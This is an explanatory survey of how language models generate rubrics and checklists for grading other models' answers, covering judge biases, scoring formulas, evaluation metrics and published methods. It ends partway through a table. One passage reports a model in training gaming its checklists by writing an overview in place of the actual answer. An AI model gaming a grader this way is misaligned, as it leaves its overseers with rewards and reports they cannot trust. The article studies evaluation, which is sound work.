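# Model-generated rubrics and checklists for grading model outputs

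## What rubrics and checklists are, and why models write them

A rubric is a set of criteria for grading answers to a task, often weighted by importance. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a teacher's unspoken sense of quality into a list of standards that other teachers can apply. Researchers now use rubrics to grade the output of large language models. They use "criterion" to mean one statement about an answer that a grader marks as met or not met, such as "the response contains exactly four sentences". A checklist is a rubric that consists only of yes/no questions, usually without weights. Increasingly, a language model also writes the criteria, and a rubric made this way is called a generated rubric.

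Rubrics are mostly for tasks without an answer key. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't check whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate, complete and suitably cautious, and several quite different replies might all be good. People can grade such replies, but this is slow and expensive. So developers give most of the grading to a judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output.

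### The trouble with one overall score

The simplest way to use a judge is to show it one answer, or two side by side, and ask for an overall verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made the early case for this, arguing that model judges are cheap to run in bulk and can give reasons. On general chat tasks, strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The paper also described two biases. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, and most of the judges in the study favoured whichever answer came first. Verbosity bias is a preference for the longer answer even when it is less clear or less accurate.

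Better models have helped only partly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of different sizes and versions on four datasets and found that stronger judges had less of both biases but were not free of them. It also found that changing the judge could change the scores of the same answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that a judge's rank could shift by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. Consistency in a judge doesn't help much either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

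Judges fail most clearly when a bad answer looks good. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that were hard in at least one of several ways, for instance because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Seven models that judged without a rubric picked the answer people preferred between 39% and 57% of the time. The pairs were chosen to be hard, so this isn't an everyday error rate. But 39% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so something in the answers is leading the judge to the wrong choice.

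Even without the biases, a judge that gives one overall score would have to decide what matters while it scores. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) points out that this makes it hard to audit what the judge took into account, or to be sure that it held two answers to the same question to the same standard.

Splitting quality into criteria makes those standards explicit. Chen, Han and colleagues distinguish holistic grading (one overall mark), analytic grading (a mark for each of several dimensions, such as clarity) and atomic grading (a yes or no on each of many minimal statements). Google Cloud's documentation gives a small atomic example. The task is to summarise an article on renewable energy in four sentences, with an optimistic tone. The generated criteria are that the response summarises the article, has exactly four sentences and keeps an optimistic tone. A sample answer that ends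 by mentioning problems with the power grid fails on tone and scores 66.7%. A reader could well argue that one sober sentence doesn't spoil the tone, and the separate verdicts at least let them see that the lost marks depend on that judgement.

Criteria help most when they are instance-specific, meaning written for the particular task. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two criteria for a medical answer. One requires the answer to include all relevant clinical facts, and the other requires guidance on the dose of acetaminophen for a user who weighs 50 kg. A judge must already know the relevant facts to apply the first, but can apply the second mostly by reading the answer. This moves the difficulty to whoever writes the criteria, who has to know what a good answer contains.

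### Three roles, and sometimes fewer than three models

Grading with a generated rubric involves three jobs. One model answers the task, a second (the generator) writes the criteria, and a third (the judge, or "verifier" in some papers) decides whether the answer meets each one. Skalnes and colleagues kept these jobs separate in their experiment on 105 health questions. GPT-5.6-Terra answered, three other models each wrote rubrics, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged.

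One model often does two of the three jobs of answering, writing criteria and judging. In RubricBench's main comparison, the same model writes criteria from the instruction and then judges by them. In GenRubric, a training method for generators, one fixed model produces and judges the answers while a different model learns to write rubrics. A developer can also use one model for all three jobs. The division of jobs matters because when one model writes both the answer and the criteria, a gap in its knowledge can cause it to omit the same fact from both.

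### From verdicts to a score

The usual score is the summed weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the summed positive weights. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, write it as

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, v(c_k, y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $y$ is the answer, $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight, and $v(c_k, y)$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Their generator labels each criterion critical, major or minor, and these labels carry weights of 5, 3 and 1. Some rubrics also include negative weights, for faults that should cost points. In a checklist without weights the score is simply the share of questions with a "yes".

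Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get mould off a bathroom wall, and a generator writes these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader to find and stop the source of the damp | 5 | met |
| Explains when the job needs a professional | 3 | not met |
| Recommends opening a window while cleaning | 1 | met |
| Stays under 200 words | 1 | met |

The score is (5 + 1 + 1) / (5 + 3 + 1 + 1), or 0.7.

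Now suppose the same answer also tells the reader to mix bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, which gives off toxic gas. No criterion covers this, the answer's worst flaw by far, so the four verdicts don't change and the score is still 0.7. An otherwise identical safe answer also gets 0.7, and if the dangerous answer added a line about professionals, it would get 1.0 and beat the safe one. A fifth criterion, "tells the reader to mix bleach with ammonia", with a weight of −5, would have lowered the original answer's score to (7 − 5) / 10, or 0.2.

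An omission is a quality that matters for the task but that no criterion checks. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a factual error that isn't penalized because the rubric lacks the criterion that would catch it. Careful judging doesn't prevent this, because the judge answers only the questions on the list.

One partial remedy is a catch-all criterion. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)*, the documentation for a commercial tool that generates rubrics, includes a sample rubric for a restaurant-booking agent. The rubric's last criterion covers any other important quality factors and has 5 of the 31 points of weight. The judge marks each criterion from 1 to 5 rather than yes or no, so an answer with full marks on everything else and the lowest mark on the catch-all still scores 0.87, far above the default pass mark of 0.5. To mark the catch-all, the judge also has to give the vague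 overall opinion that the other criteria were meant to replace. Microsoft recommends also running separate evaluators for safety and harmful content, to cover risks the rubric doesn't measure.

### What expert rubrics cost

Omissions would presumably be rarer if qualified people wrote every rubric. Researchers usually use such expert rubrics as the reference for generated ones, but they take many hours to write. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. One person drafted each prompt with its criteria, a second sent it back for revision until satisfied, and a third made final changes. The 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours of human labour, which is about 28 hours per prompt, or a little over an hour per criterion.

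These averages overstate the price of the criteria alone, because the total also covers work on the prompts. But specialists in each prompt's subject would probably charge more than these "experts", who had a strong science or engineering background and worked on topics they knew. Tkachenko and colleagues put the number of physicians who wrote rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, in the hundreds.

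The work also grows with every new task, as Skalnes and colleagues observe, since a rubric about one patient's dose is no use for the next patient. People can manage this for a benchmark of a hundred prompts, but training can take far more rubrics. Chen, Li and colleagues started their rubric generator on 180,000 existing examples before adding 27,000 of their own. At the ResearchRubrics pace, people would have needed about five million hours to write those 180,000, while a language model can draft a rubric in a single call.

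Sharma and colleagues kept models out of writing rubrics altogether. They worried that it would be circular for models to write the standards for other models. They also worried about anchoring, because a person who only reviews a model's draft may settle for what it already contains.

### A short history

In 2023, methods such as G-Eval used a model to score every text in a dataset on the same general criteria. In 2024, TICK had a model write a separate checklist of yes/no questions for each instruction. In 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* and related work used rubric scores as a training signal. Commercial tools also began to appear that year. In June, *How good is your AI?* (Sigler and Nardini, 2025) announced a Google Cloud feature that generates separate criteria for every item in a test set. A year later, *Build 2026* (Kohlmeier, 2026) announced a public preview of rubric evaluators in Foundry,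 Microsoft's platform for building AI agents. These evaluators derive weighted criteria from a description of an agent's purpose, so one rubric applies to all of that agent's conversations.

### Three ways of testing a rubric

Researchers mostly use three tests to tell good generated rubrics from bad ones. The mould example shows how each test can fail to detect an omission.

**Preference accuracy** is the share of answer pairs in which the judge, using the rubric, picks the answer that people preferred. Measuring it requires no expert rubric, and guessing gives 50%. Tkachenko and colleagues use a stricter variant that counts only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.10, because a smaller gap may be noise in the judge's verdicts. They regard human preferences as coarser and noisier than expert rubrics, which seems right, since each pair records only a choice and not the reason for it.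 A rubric can lead the judge to the preferred answer for a bad reason. It can also miss any fault that the two answers share. If both tell the reader to mix bleach with ammonia, leaving out a criterion about it doesn't lower the rubric's preference accuracy.

**Rank correlation** compares the order in which two rubrics place the same answers. The judge scores a pool of answers with the generated rubric and again with the expert one, and the researcher ranks the answers both ways. The usual measure is Spearman's coefficient, which for $n$ answers without ties is

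$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an answer's two ranks. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the pool holds eight answers and one of them recommends the toxic mixture. The expert rubric puts that answer last. The generated rubric puts it fifth, and otherwise agrees. The correlation is still 0.86. If no answer in the pool recommends the mixture, the omission has no effect at all.

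The choice of which pool of answers to score therefore matters a good deal. Chen, Li and colleagues correlate the scores of eight models' answers to one question, then average over questions. *RubricRAG* (2026) uses physicians' answers, one per question, and correlates across questions, so its figures and GenRubric's aren't comparable. Skalnes and colleagues found that the correlation changed with the pool, while the ranking of the generators stayed fairly stable. Rank correlation looks better suited to choosing between generators than to measuring how good any one of them is.

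**Criterion matching** compares the two lists directly, without using answers. Rubric recall is the share of the expert rubric's criteria that also appear in the generated rubric. The unmatched rate is the share of generated criteria that match nothing in the expert rubric. RubricBench calls this the "hallucination rate", which is harsh, because an unmatched criterion might be padding or a sound point that the experts didn't think of. If an expert rubric for the mould question had the same four criteria plus the one about bleach, the generated rubric would have a recall of 0.8 and an unmatched rate of 0. A rubric that included the bleach criterion but lacked the word limit would get the same figures. Plain matching doesn't account for how much a missing criterion matters or how often real answers would fail it.

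Measured agreement between rubrics also depends heavily on what counts as a match. Skalnes and colleagues had a model compare the same rubrics under several definitions, and combined recall with the share of generated criteria that matched into one score between 0 and 1. The score was around 0.5 when loose similarity was enough, and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically entail the other.

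## Writing criteria from the task alone

The simplest way to generate a rubric is to give a model only the task, without sample answers, a reference answer or expert notes. The model lists what a good answer would need and turns each item into a yes/no question for the judge to answer. This works even for a task that nobody has attempted yet, but the checklist can draw only on the task itself and what the model learned in training.

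### How TICK writes a checklist

Jonathan Cook and colleagues set out a standard version of this method, TICK, in their 2024 paper *TICKing All the Boxes*. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reuses their prompt template and prints it in full. The generator receives one instruction and some worked examples, and has to analyse the instruction before it writes any questions. The questions may cover requirements that the instruction states, or "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain". Three rules follow:

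- A "yes" must always mean that the answer succeeded.
- The list must cover everything directly relevant, and leave out anything that isn't very clearly relevant.
- Each question must be about a specific aspect of the answer, in the instruction's own words where possible.

A final line sets the length, which in most cases should be between two and eight questions.

Most of these rules make the judge's work easier, but they also tilt the checklist towards requirements the user stated. Those are clearly relevant, whereas including an unstated expectation means guessing, which the template discourages.

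The length limit had little effect on average checklist length in one comparison. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, reran TICK's prompt with GPT-4o on 754 inputs. They left out the worked examples because Cook and colleagues hadn't specified which ones they used. The checklists averaged 4.9 questions and ranged from two to ten, so not all of them kept to the limit. A similar prompt with the same three rules but no limit produced an average of 4.6 questions, though one checklist had 19.

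Requiring more questions changed what the checklists covered. For a request about staying productive while working from home, the prompt with no limit on the number of questions produced broad ones, such as whether the suggestions were clear and actionable. When Furuhashi and colleagues required 50% more questions, the generator added a check for guidance on setting goals or prioritising tasks. This check is more specific but also more of a guess, since good advice on working from home needn't mention goals.

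Cook and colleagues also used checklists to improve answers. As Furuhashi and colleagues describe the procedure, a model writes an answer and a checklist, the answer is graded against the checklist, and the model revises the answer over several rounds. Because the checklist doesn't change, revision can fix faults that its questions cover but gives the model no reason to look for others. After ten rounds, the mould-cleaning answer from the previous section could still include the instruction to mix bleach with ammonia.

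Furuhashi and colleagues tried revising the checklist instead. The model that wrote the checklist rated it, wrote feedback and produced a new version. Across 50 tasks from InFoBench, a set of instructions for testing models, the total number of questions barely changed, from 245 to 244, though some of the new wording was probably better.

InFoBench also has human-written checklists to compare against. Furuhashi and colleagues examined 158 generated questions, from TICK's prompt and five others, and matched 104 to a human-written question. The unmatched generated questions often covered something important that the instruction didn't state, while the unmatched human questions were mostly about the format of the output. The models did better here than the tilt in the prompt would suggest. However, the 158 questions aren't a random sample, because the researchers had picked ones that noticeably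 affected how well a judge agreed with people.

Cook and colleagues reported that their checklists brought the verdicts of 2024 models closer to human verdicts, but Furuhashi and colleagues later got mixed results.

### Stated requirements and guesses

A real prompt shows what the generator has to work with. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, collected 1,024 tasks from people's conversations with chatbots and had models write a checklist for each. One user wanted an essay on how the G20 summit affects the global economy, trade and development, and on the role of young people in shaping the future. The essay had to be over 1,200 words long and "beautiful and poetic", with an extensive vocabulary, plenty of factual and empirical data, and some references to ancient Indian history. The paper prints six questions from the checklist:

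| What the question checks | Stated by the user? | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,200 words | Yes | Padding |
| Beautiful, poetic language and extensive vocabulary | Yes | Whatever suits the judge's taste |
| A significant amount of factual and empirical data | Yes | Invented statistics, unless the judge checks them |
| The role of young people | Yes | A passing mention |
| Ancient Indian historical references | Yes | Irrelevant or mistaken references |
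| A clear and logical structure | No | Most competent essays |

The checklist covers the stated constraints well. A judge who enjoyed the prose and overlooked the request for Indian history would now have to answer a question about it. Only one of the six requirements, a clear structure, was not stated in the task, and it would apply to almost any essay.

Other criteria are harder to write from the task alone. India hosted the G20 summit in 2023, which may be why the user wanted ancient Indian references. If so, an essay about G20 summits in general would disappoint them, and none of the six questions would reveal the problem. The questions also don't require any specific facts. A generator could have required a correct figure for the G20's share of world trade, for example, but only if it could produce that figure and predict that the user would care about it.

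Some unstated requirements follow from the task. For RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues had people write rubrics from the instruction alone, without seeing any answers. One of their examples is a walking tour for the elderly, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user doesn't ask for them. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should likewise avoid jargon. A careful person can therefore infer many requirements from the instruction and common sense, but nobody can tell from the G20 prompt whether the user is a student with a strict teacher or someone writing a speech.

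### Adding a second model, or people

Lin and colleagues combined the output of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus into a checklist of five to ten questions per task, to reduce the bias of any single model. Human reviewers then checked that the questions were clear, interpretable and relevant. Reviewers can remove a bad question this way, but they could approve every question on a list without noticing that an important one is missing. A second model helps with omissions only where it generates a question the first one didn't.

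WildBench also relies less on the checklist than TICK does. The judge is told to use the questions as a guide but not to limit its assessment to them, and then gives the answer an overall mark from 1 to 10. If the judge notices a fault that the checklist missed, it can lower the mark, but the mark is no longer determined by the separate verdicts. Lin and colleagues found that removing the checklists slightly lowered the correlation between WildBench's scores for models and human ratings of those models, from 0.925 to 0.905.

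Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, gave people a larger part. Their method doesn't produce instance-specific checklists. It produces one set of questions for a whole class of texts, such as news summaries, in four steps:

1. People choose broad dimensions of quality, such as fluency, and divide each into narrower ones, such as grammar and readability.
2. For each narrower dimension there is a seed question, for example "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"
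3. GPT-4o expands the seeds. It adds questions from a different angle (are all the sentences complete?) and questions with more detail (are proper nouns spelled correctly?).
4. GPT-4o then filters out questions that repeat each other, don't belong to the dimension, or have a "yes" that wouldn't mean better quality.

For summaries, this produces roughly 25 questions per dimension. Lee and colleagues also considered letting a model choose the narrower dimensions, but found that it often strayed from the definitions, for example by confusing coherence with fluency. People checked the two steps that the model did run, adding questions and filtering them. Over 90% of the added questions met the requirements. The filter did somewhat less well, mainly because it left in some overlapping questions, but removing those by hand barely changed the results.

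The checklist mainly improved consistency between judges. Lee and colleagues had 12 models judge the same summaries and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.48 with the checklist and 0.09 with G-Eval, an earlier method that scores each dimension on a numerical scale.

People choose CheckEval's dimensions, so the model can't leave out one they have listed, such as fluency. But because the same questions apply to every summary, they can't check for a fact that a particular summary must include.

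### Five ways to generate a checklist

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) is an open-source library that gives published methods a common interface. It distinguishes five approaches, including TICK and CheckEval, by what the generator starts from.

| Approach | What the generator starts from | One checklist for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task, sometimes with a reference answer | Each task | TICK |
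| Contrastive | Better and worse answers to the task | Each task | Candidate-based RLCF |
| Inductive | Comments from reviewers or users | A whole dataset | Checklists from feedback on clinical notes |
| Deductive | Dimensions of quality that experts defined | A whole dataset | CheckEval |
| Interactive | Dimensions, plus people and models thinking aloud as they evaluate | A whole dataset | InteractEval |

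The direct approach also includes RocketEval, which gives the generator a reference answer and adjusts the score for the judge's confidence. The boundaries between approaches aren't strict, because a developer can add a reference answer to a direct prompt or reviewers' comments to a contrastive one. The taxonomy is still useful for thinking about omissions, because the approaches differ in what information they add to what the generator already knows. Without a reference answer, the direct approach adds nothing beyond the task.

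To check that the library worked, Zhou and Tan ran TICK on 100 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each task has one preferred and one rejected answer. GPT-5 mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 judged. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15. A contrastive method did slightly worse, scoring the preferred answer higher in 70 pairs and lower in 16. Zhou and Tan didn't report how GPT-5 would have done with no checklist, so we can't tell whether the checklists are the reason TICK's scores track preferences.

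The ties arise partly because five unweighted questions allow only six different scores, so two decent answers will often get the same one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that TICK-style checklists only slightly reduced a judge's circular preferences, where it favours A over B and B over C but not A over C. The paper suggests that the questions weren't fine-grained enough to separate similar answers.

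Zhou and Tan tested the methods that write one checklist per dataset on 100 summaries from SummEval, which experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The correlation between CheckEval's scores and the experts' ratings ranged from 0.54 for relevance to 0.81 for fluency. InteractEval did better on every dimension except fluency. Relevance was the weakest dimension for both methods, which makes sense because what is relevant depends most on the particular article.

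Zhou and Tan also compared four of the approaches on 100 replies that researchers had written to reviews of their conference papers. Direct checklists, written for each review, were best at separating the replies for accepted papers from those for rejected ones. The checklists based on fixed dimensions were best at predicting whether the reviewer would change their rating. All four correlated only weakly with the ratings themselves, between 0.19 and 0.27, so the comparison doesn't give much reason to choose one over another.

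### What makes a criterion usable

A judge has to be able to apply a criterion, whichever approach produced it. The style guide in Tkachenko and colleagues' generator prompts requires each criterion to test one thing, have an explicit pass condition, need no outside reference, and make sense without the other criteria. Other guides are similar, and their examples show why the rules exist and where they conflict.

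Each criterion should contain only one requirement. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives the bad example of a criterion that requires the response to name George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms. If an answer has only the first fact, the judge must either fail it or overlook the gap. Two separate criteria would give it partial credit. By this standard, the G20 question about poetic language and vocabulary should be two questions.

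Splitting criteria can also lead to double counting. The authoring guidelines for *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses rubrics, warn against having one criterion for "Bob is the victim" and another for "Larry killed Bob". Any answer that meets the second also meets the first, so it earns credit twice for identifying the victim.

**A criterion needs a clear pass condition.** *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a rubric that lacks one, which awards ten points if a summary of a study "is clear and sufficiently detailed". Two judges could disagree about whether a summary meets that standard without either being wrong. Subjective words are acceptable if the rubric explains how to apply them, for instance by counting an explanation as clear if it defines the term and gives one example.

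But making a criterion more precise can make it miss what the user wanted. The *GIM* guidelines replace "clearly formatted to be easy to read" with "Uses a bullet-point list". The second is far easier to judge, but an answer in a neat table would fail it, and an unreadable list of forty bullet points would pass. It is a good criterion if the task asked for bullet points, but otherwise the requirement is arbitrary.

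**A criterion should include any facts the judge needs to check it.** *Chasing the Tail* gives "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as a bad criterion and "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as a good one. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same example and adds that a judge shouldn't have to search for anything. A criterion about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics should therefore list the three winners. This matters particularly in the set-up of Tkachenko and colleagues, whose judge sees only the answer and a single criterion, not the original task.

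This last property is the hardest for a generator that has only the task. It needs the answer to write the good version of the Canada criterion, and TICK's advice to reuse the instruction's own words leads more naturally to the bad version. Furuhashi and colleagues tested a small remedy by telling the generator to consider what answers it would expect. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, their basic prompt produced a question about whether the response applied the power rule correctly. With the extra line, the question was whether the response had simplified the derivative to 4x + 5.

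The second question is much easier for a weak judge to answer, but it depends on the generator getting the calculus right. If the generator had computed the answer as 4x + 10, it could have written an equally clear, atomic and self-contained question that failed every correct response. A vaguer question would at least have left the judge a chance to grade those responses correctly. Putting the answer in a criterion is therefore a good idea when the generator is reliable on the subject, but risky otherwise.

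Well-formed criteria don't make up for a requirement that the generator omitted. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had a model write rubrics for spreadsheet tasks from the task description alone and then use them to grade attempts. These rubrics passed 42.6% of the wrong outputs. When the same model could compare several attempted solutions before writing, its rubrics passed 29.5%.

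## Writing criteria from example answers, documents and human preferences

A generator given only the task has to predict how answers will go wrong. Developers can also give it extra material such as sample answers, expert rubrics for similar questions, source documents or records of which answers people preferred. The criteria it adds to the rubric depend heavily on which of these it receives and, for sample answers, on which models wrote them.

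### Answers that fail

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, treat a requirement as anything in an instruction that an answer can't leave out without failing. They look for requirements in three steps:

1. Four small models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction.
2. A larger model, with 72 billion parameters, reads the instruction and the answers and writes a checklist of all the ways such answers could fail.
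3. The larger model also gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.

They ran this procedure on 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. One user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and the checklist questions were whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. One sampled answer began in Spanish and then turned into fragments of several languages. A judge without a checklist gave it 100 out of 100, the same score as a correct translation. When the judge scored it on the checklist questions, it received 0.

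Viswanathan and colleagues also compared these checklists with ones that the same generator wrote from the instruction alone. They rated checklists for 50 easy instructions by hand, and scored the ones from sample answers higher for limiting each question to one thing (90 against 68 out of 100) and for comprehensiveness (82 against 74). GPT-4o rated checklists for 500 instructions and also judged the ones from sample answers better overall, but slightly less comprehensive (65 against 69). The sample answers therefore seem to have improved the questions, but it isn't clear that they reduced omissions. A model they trained against the checklists from sample answers did better on two of three instruction-following benchmarks than one trained against the checklists from the instruction alone, and about the same on the third.

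Failed answers help only if the generator can detect the failure. A jumble of languages is easy to spot, but a generator may miss a plausible false claim if it would make the same error. Some failures appear only during training. In early training experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the model being trained sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, and still did well on its checklists. They then added a question to every checklist, with the full weight of 100, on whether the response directly addresses the request without off-topic material and suits the context. This question is a narrower version of the catch-all criterion in Microsoft's sample rubric, and people wrote it after seeing the problem.

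### Answers that are already good

Weak answers mostly show basic mistakes, and a rubric that covers only those gives many good answers the same score. The method in *Chasing the Tail* is meant to break these ties. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the task alone. A judge uses it to score a pool of sample answers and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 then compares these two and revises the rubric to separate them, by adding, rewriting, splitting or deleting criteria. The cycle can repeat with a new top pair.

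One example concerns a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye who now has violent chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected diagnosis, a dangerous blood clot in a vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. After comparing them, GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only the first answer did. With this and some smaller changes, the first answer scored 25 out of 27 and the second scored 22.

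Only the second answer explained how an infection near the eye can spread backwards through the veins of the face, but the new rubric has no criterion for this strength. A generator can find differences by comparing answers, but selecting the ones that matter took medical judgement in this case.

The reason for concentrating on strong answers comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its rubric score and $\beta$ controls how close the model must stay to its original behaviour. If true quality and rubric scores both start out spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average true quality after training is

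$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that the rubric scores at $u$. The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. With $\beta = 0.2$, for example, answers in the top tenth of the score range go from 10% of the model's output to about 40%. Putting those answers in the wrong order therefore costs much more than confusing two poor ones.

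The experiments fit this theory reasonably well. On pairs of stronger answers, the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time before any comparisons and 49.2% after four. Ties counted as errors, so these figures shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On pairs of weaker answers the gain was smaller, from 66.2% to 68.9%. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so these figures measure agreement with the model that wrote them, not with people. Scores on HealthBench are better evidence, because physicians wrote its criteria. A model trained with the first rubrics scored 0.30 there, and one trained with rubrics refined on strong answers from 16 different models scored 0.35.

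But comparing only strong answers can also miss a criterion that the rubric needs. None of those 16 models is likely to tell anyone to mix bleach with ammonia, so comparing their answers to the mould question wouldn't produce a criterion against it. The model in training had only 8 billion parameters and could well make mistakes that the stronger models don't. If an answer with such a mistake was otherwise good, it would score highly, and grading errors do the most harm among high-scoring answers. Including weaker answers in the pool would probably be safer, and the paper's analysis of revisions supports this. Of the revisions that introduced penalties or prohibitions, 56.5% came from comparing answers by a weaker model, while the stronger model's answers more often led to splitting a complex criterion into parts.

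### Splitting criteria that most answers meet

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, by Shen, Qiu and colleagues, uses sample answers to detect criteria that are too broad. If nearly every answer meets a criterion, it can't help much in choosing between them. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, works like this when GPT-4o is the generator:

1. GPT-4o reads the task and eight sample answers, four of its own and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes a first set of criteria.
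2. For any criterion that more than two of the answers meet, it writes narrower ones.
3. One filter discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. Another discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The loop continues until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

For the mould question, the criterion "tells the reader to find and stop the source of the damp" might be split into separate criteria about checking the extractor fan and looking for a leaking pipe. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs for difficult questions in areas such as reasoning, maths and coding, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting can go too far, because a very narrow criterion may describe only a quirk of one sample answer.

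More criteria also help less when they overlap. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on how often a rubric picks the worse of two answers. In the simplest case, where all $m$ criteria are equally informative and equally correlated, it is

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is how strongly each criterion's verdict tends to favour the better answer, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its noise, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the noise in any two criteria. The second fraction is the effective number of criteria. If $\rho$ is 0.2, seven criteria are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones and twenty are equivalent to 4.2, and adding more can never raise the effective number above 5.

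This is why the method also adjusts the weights, setting them in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of covariances between criteria and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. It estimates $\Sigma$ from the judge's verdicts alone, without data on which answers people prefer. Suppose a rubric has three equally variable criteria, two with a correlation of 0.8 and a third unrelated to them. Their weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the overlapping pair accounts for 60% of the total weight instead of 67%. The filter for repetition is still necessary because the correction is only partial. Two nearly identical criteria would each get about 0.71 and together count for 1.4 times as much as an independent one. On 10,200 pairs with human preferences, accuracy was 73.7% with these weights, 71.2% with equal weights and 72.6% with weights chosen by a model.

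The choice of sample answers mattered more than the weights. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on 350 JudgeBench pairs, which was 55.6% without a rubric and lower with a rubric generated from the task alone.

| Source of the sample answers | Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | One pass, no splitting | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full method | 73.3% |
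| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | Full method | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o only | Full method | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | Full method | 60.3% |

When GPT-4o was given only its own answers, the full method did worse than a single pass that included Gemini's answers. Shen and colleagues suggest that a second model exposes the generator to other styles of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, and Gemini's samples sometimes contained it when GPT-4o's didn't. Under either explanation, a generator seems to benefit much less from its own answers than from those of a different strong model.

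The filter in the third step is the riskiest part of the method. It compares answers from GPT-4o with answers from Llama 3 8B and discards any criterion that favours Llama's, on the assumption that it probably rewards worse answers. That assumption is often sensible, but GPT-4o's answers can be the worse ones. If GPT-4o tended to overstate its confidence and Llama didn't, the filter would delete a criterion that rewarded honest uncertainty. Shen and colleagues recognise that the filter can fail where people value caution, brevity, calibrated uncertainty or some kinds of refusal, and they advise switching it off in such areas or checking against several strong models. Their ablations on JudgeBench vary the stopping rule and the sample answers but not this filter, so they don't show how much it helps.

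*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, reuses this method's prompts but not its loop. It filters criteria against a ranking of 16 models rather than a single weak model, so the filter depends less on the quirks of one pair of models. However, a criterion that most of the top models fail might still look like a mistake.

### Expert rubrics for similar questions

Sample answers come from models, so rubrics based on them can miss the same things the models miss. *RubricRAG*, by Dhole and Agichtein, uses existing expert rubrics instead. For a new health question, a search model finds the 20 most similar HealthBench questions that already have rubrics written by physicians. Qwen3-14B then uses those questions and rubrics to write criteria for the new question, some with negative points.

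Dhole and Agichtein compared this with five other settings on 300 questions. The table shows how well scores from each generated rubric correlated with scores from the physicians' rubric, and the average score under each kind of rubric.

| What the generator had | Rank correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Rubrics for 20 random questions | 0.466 | 0.397 |
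| Reinforcement learning, mainly for similarity to expert rubrics | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| Fine-tuning on expert rubrics | 0.457 | 0.287 |
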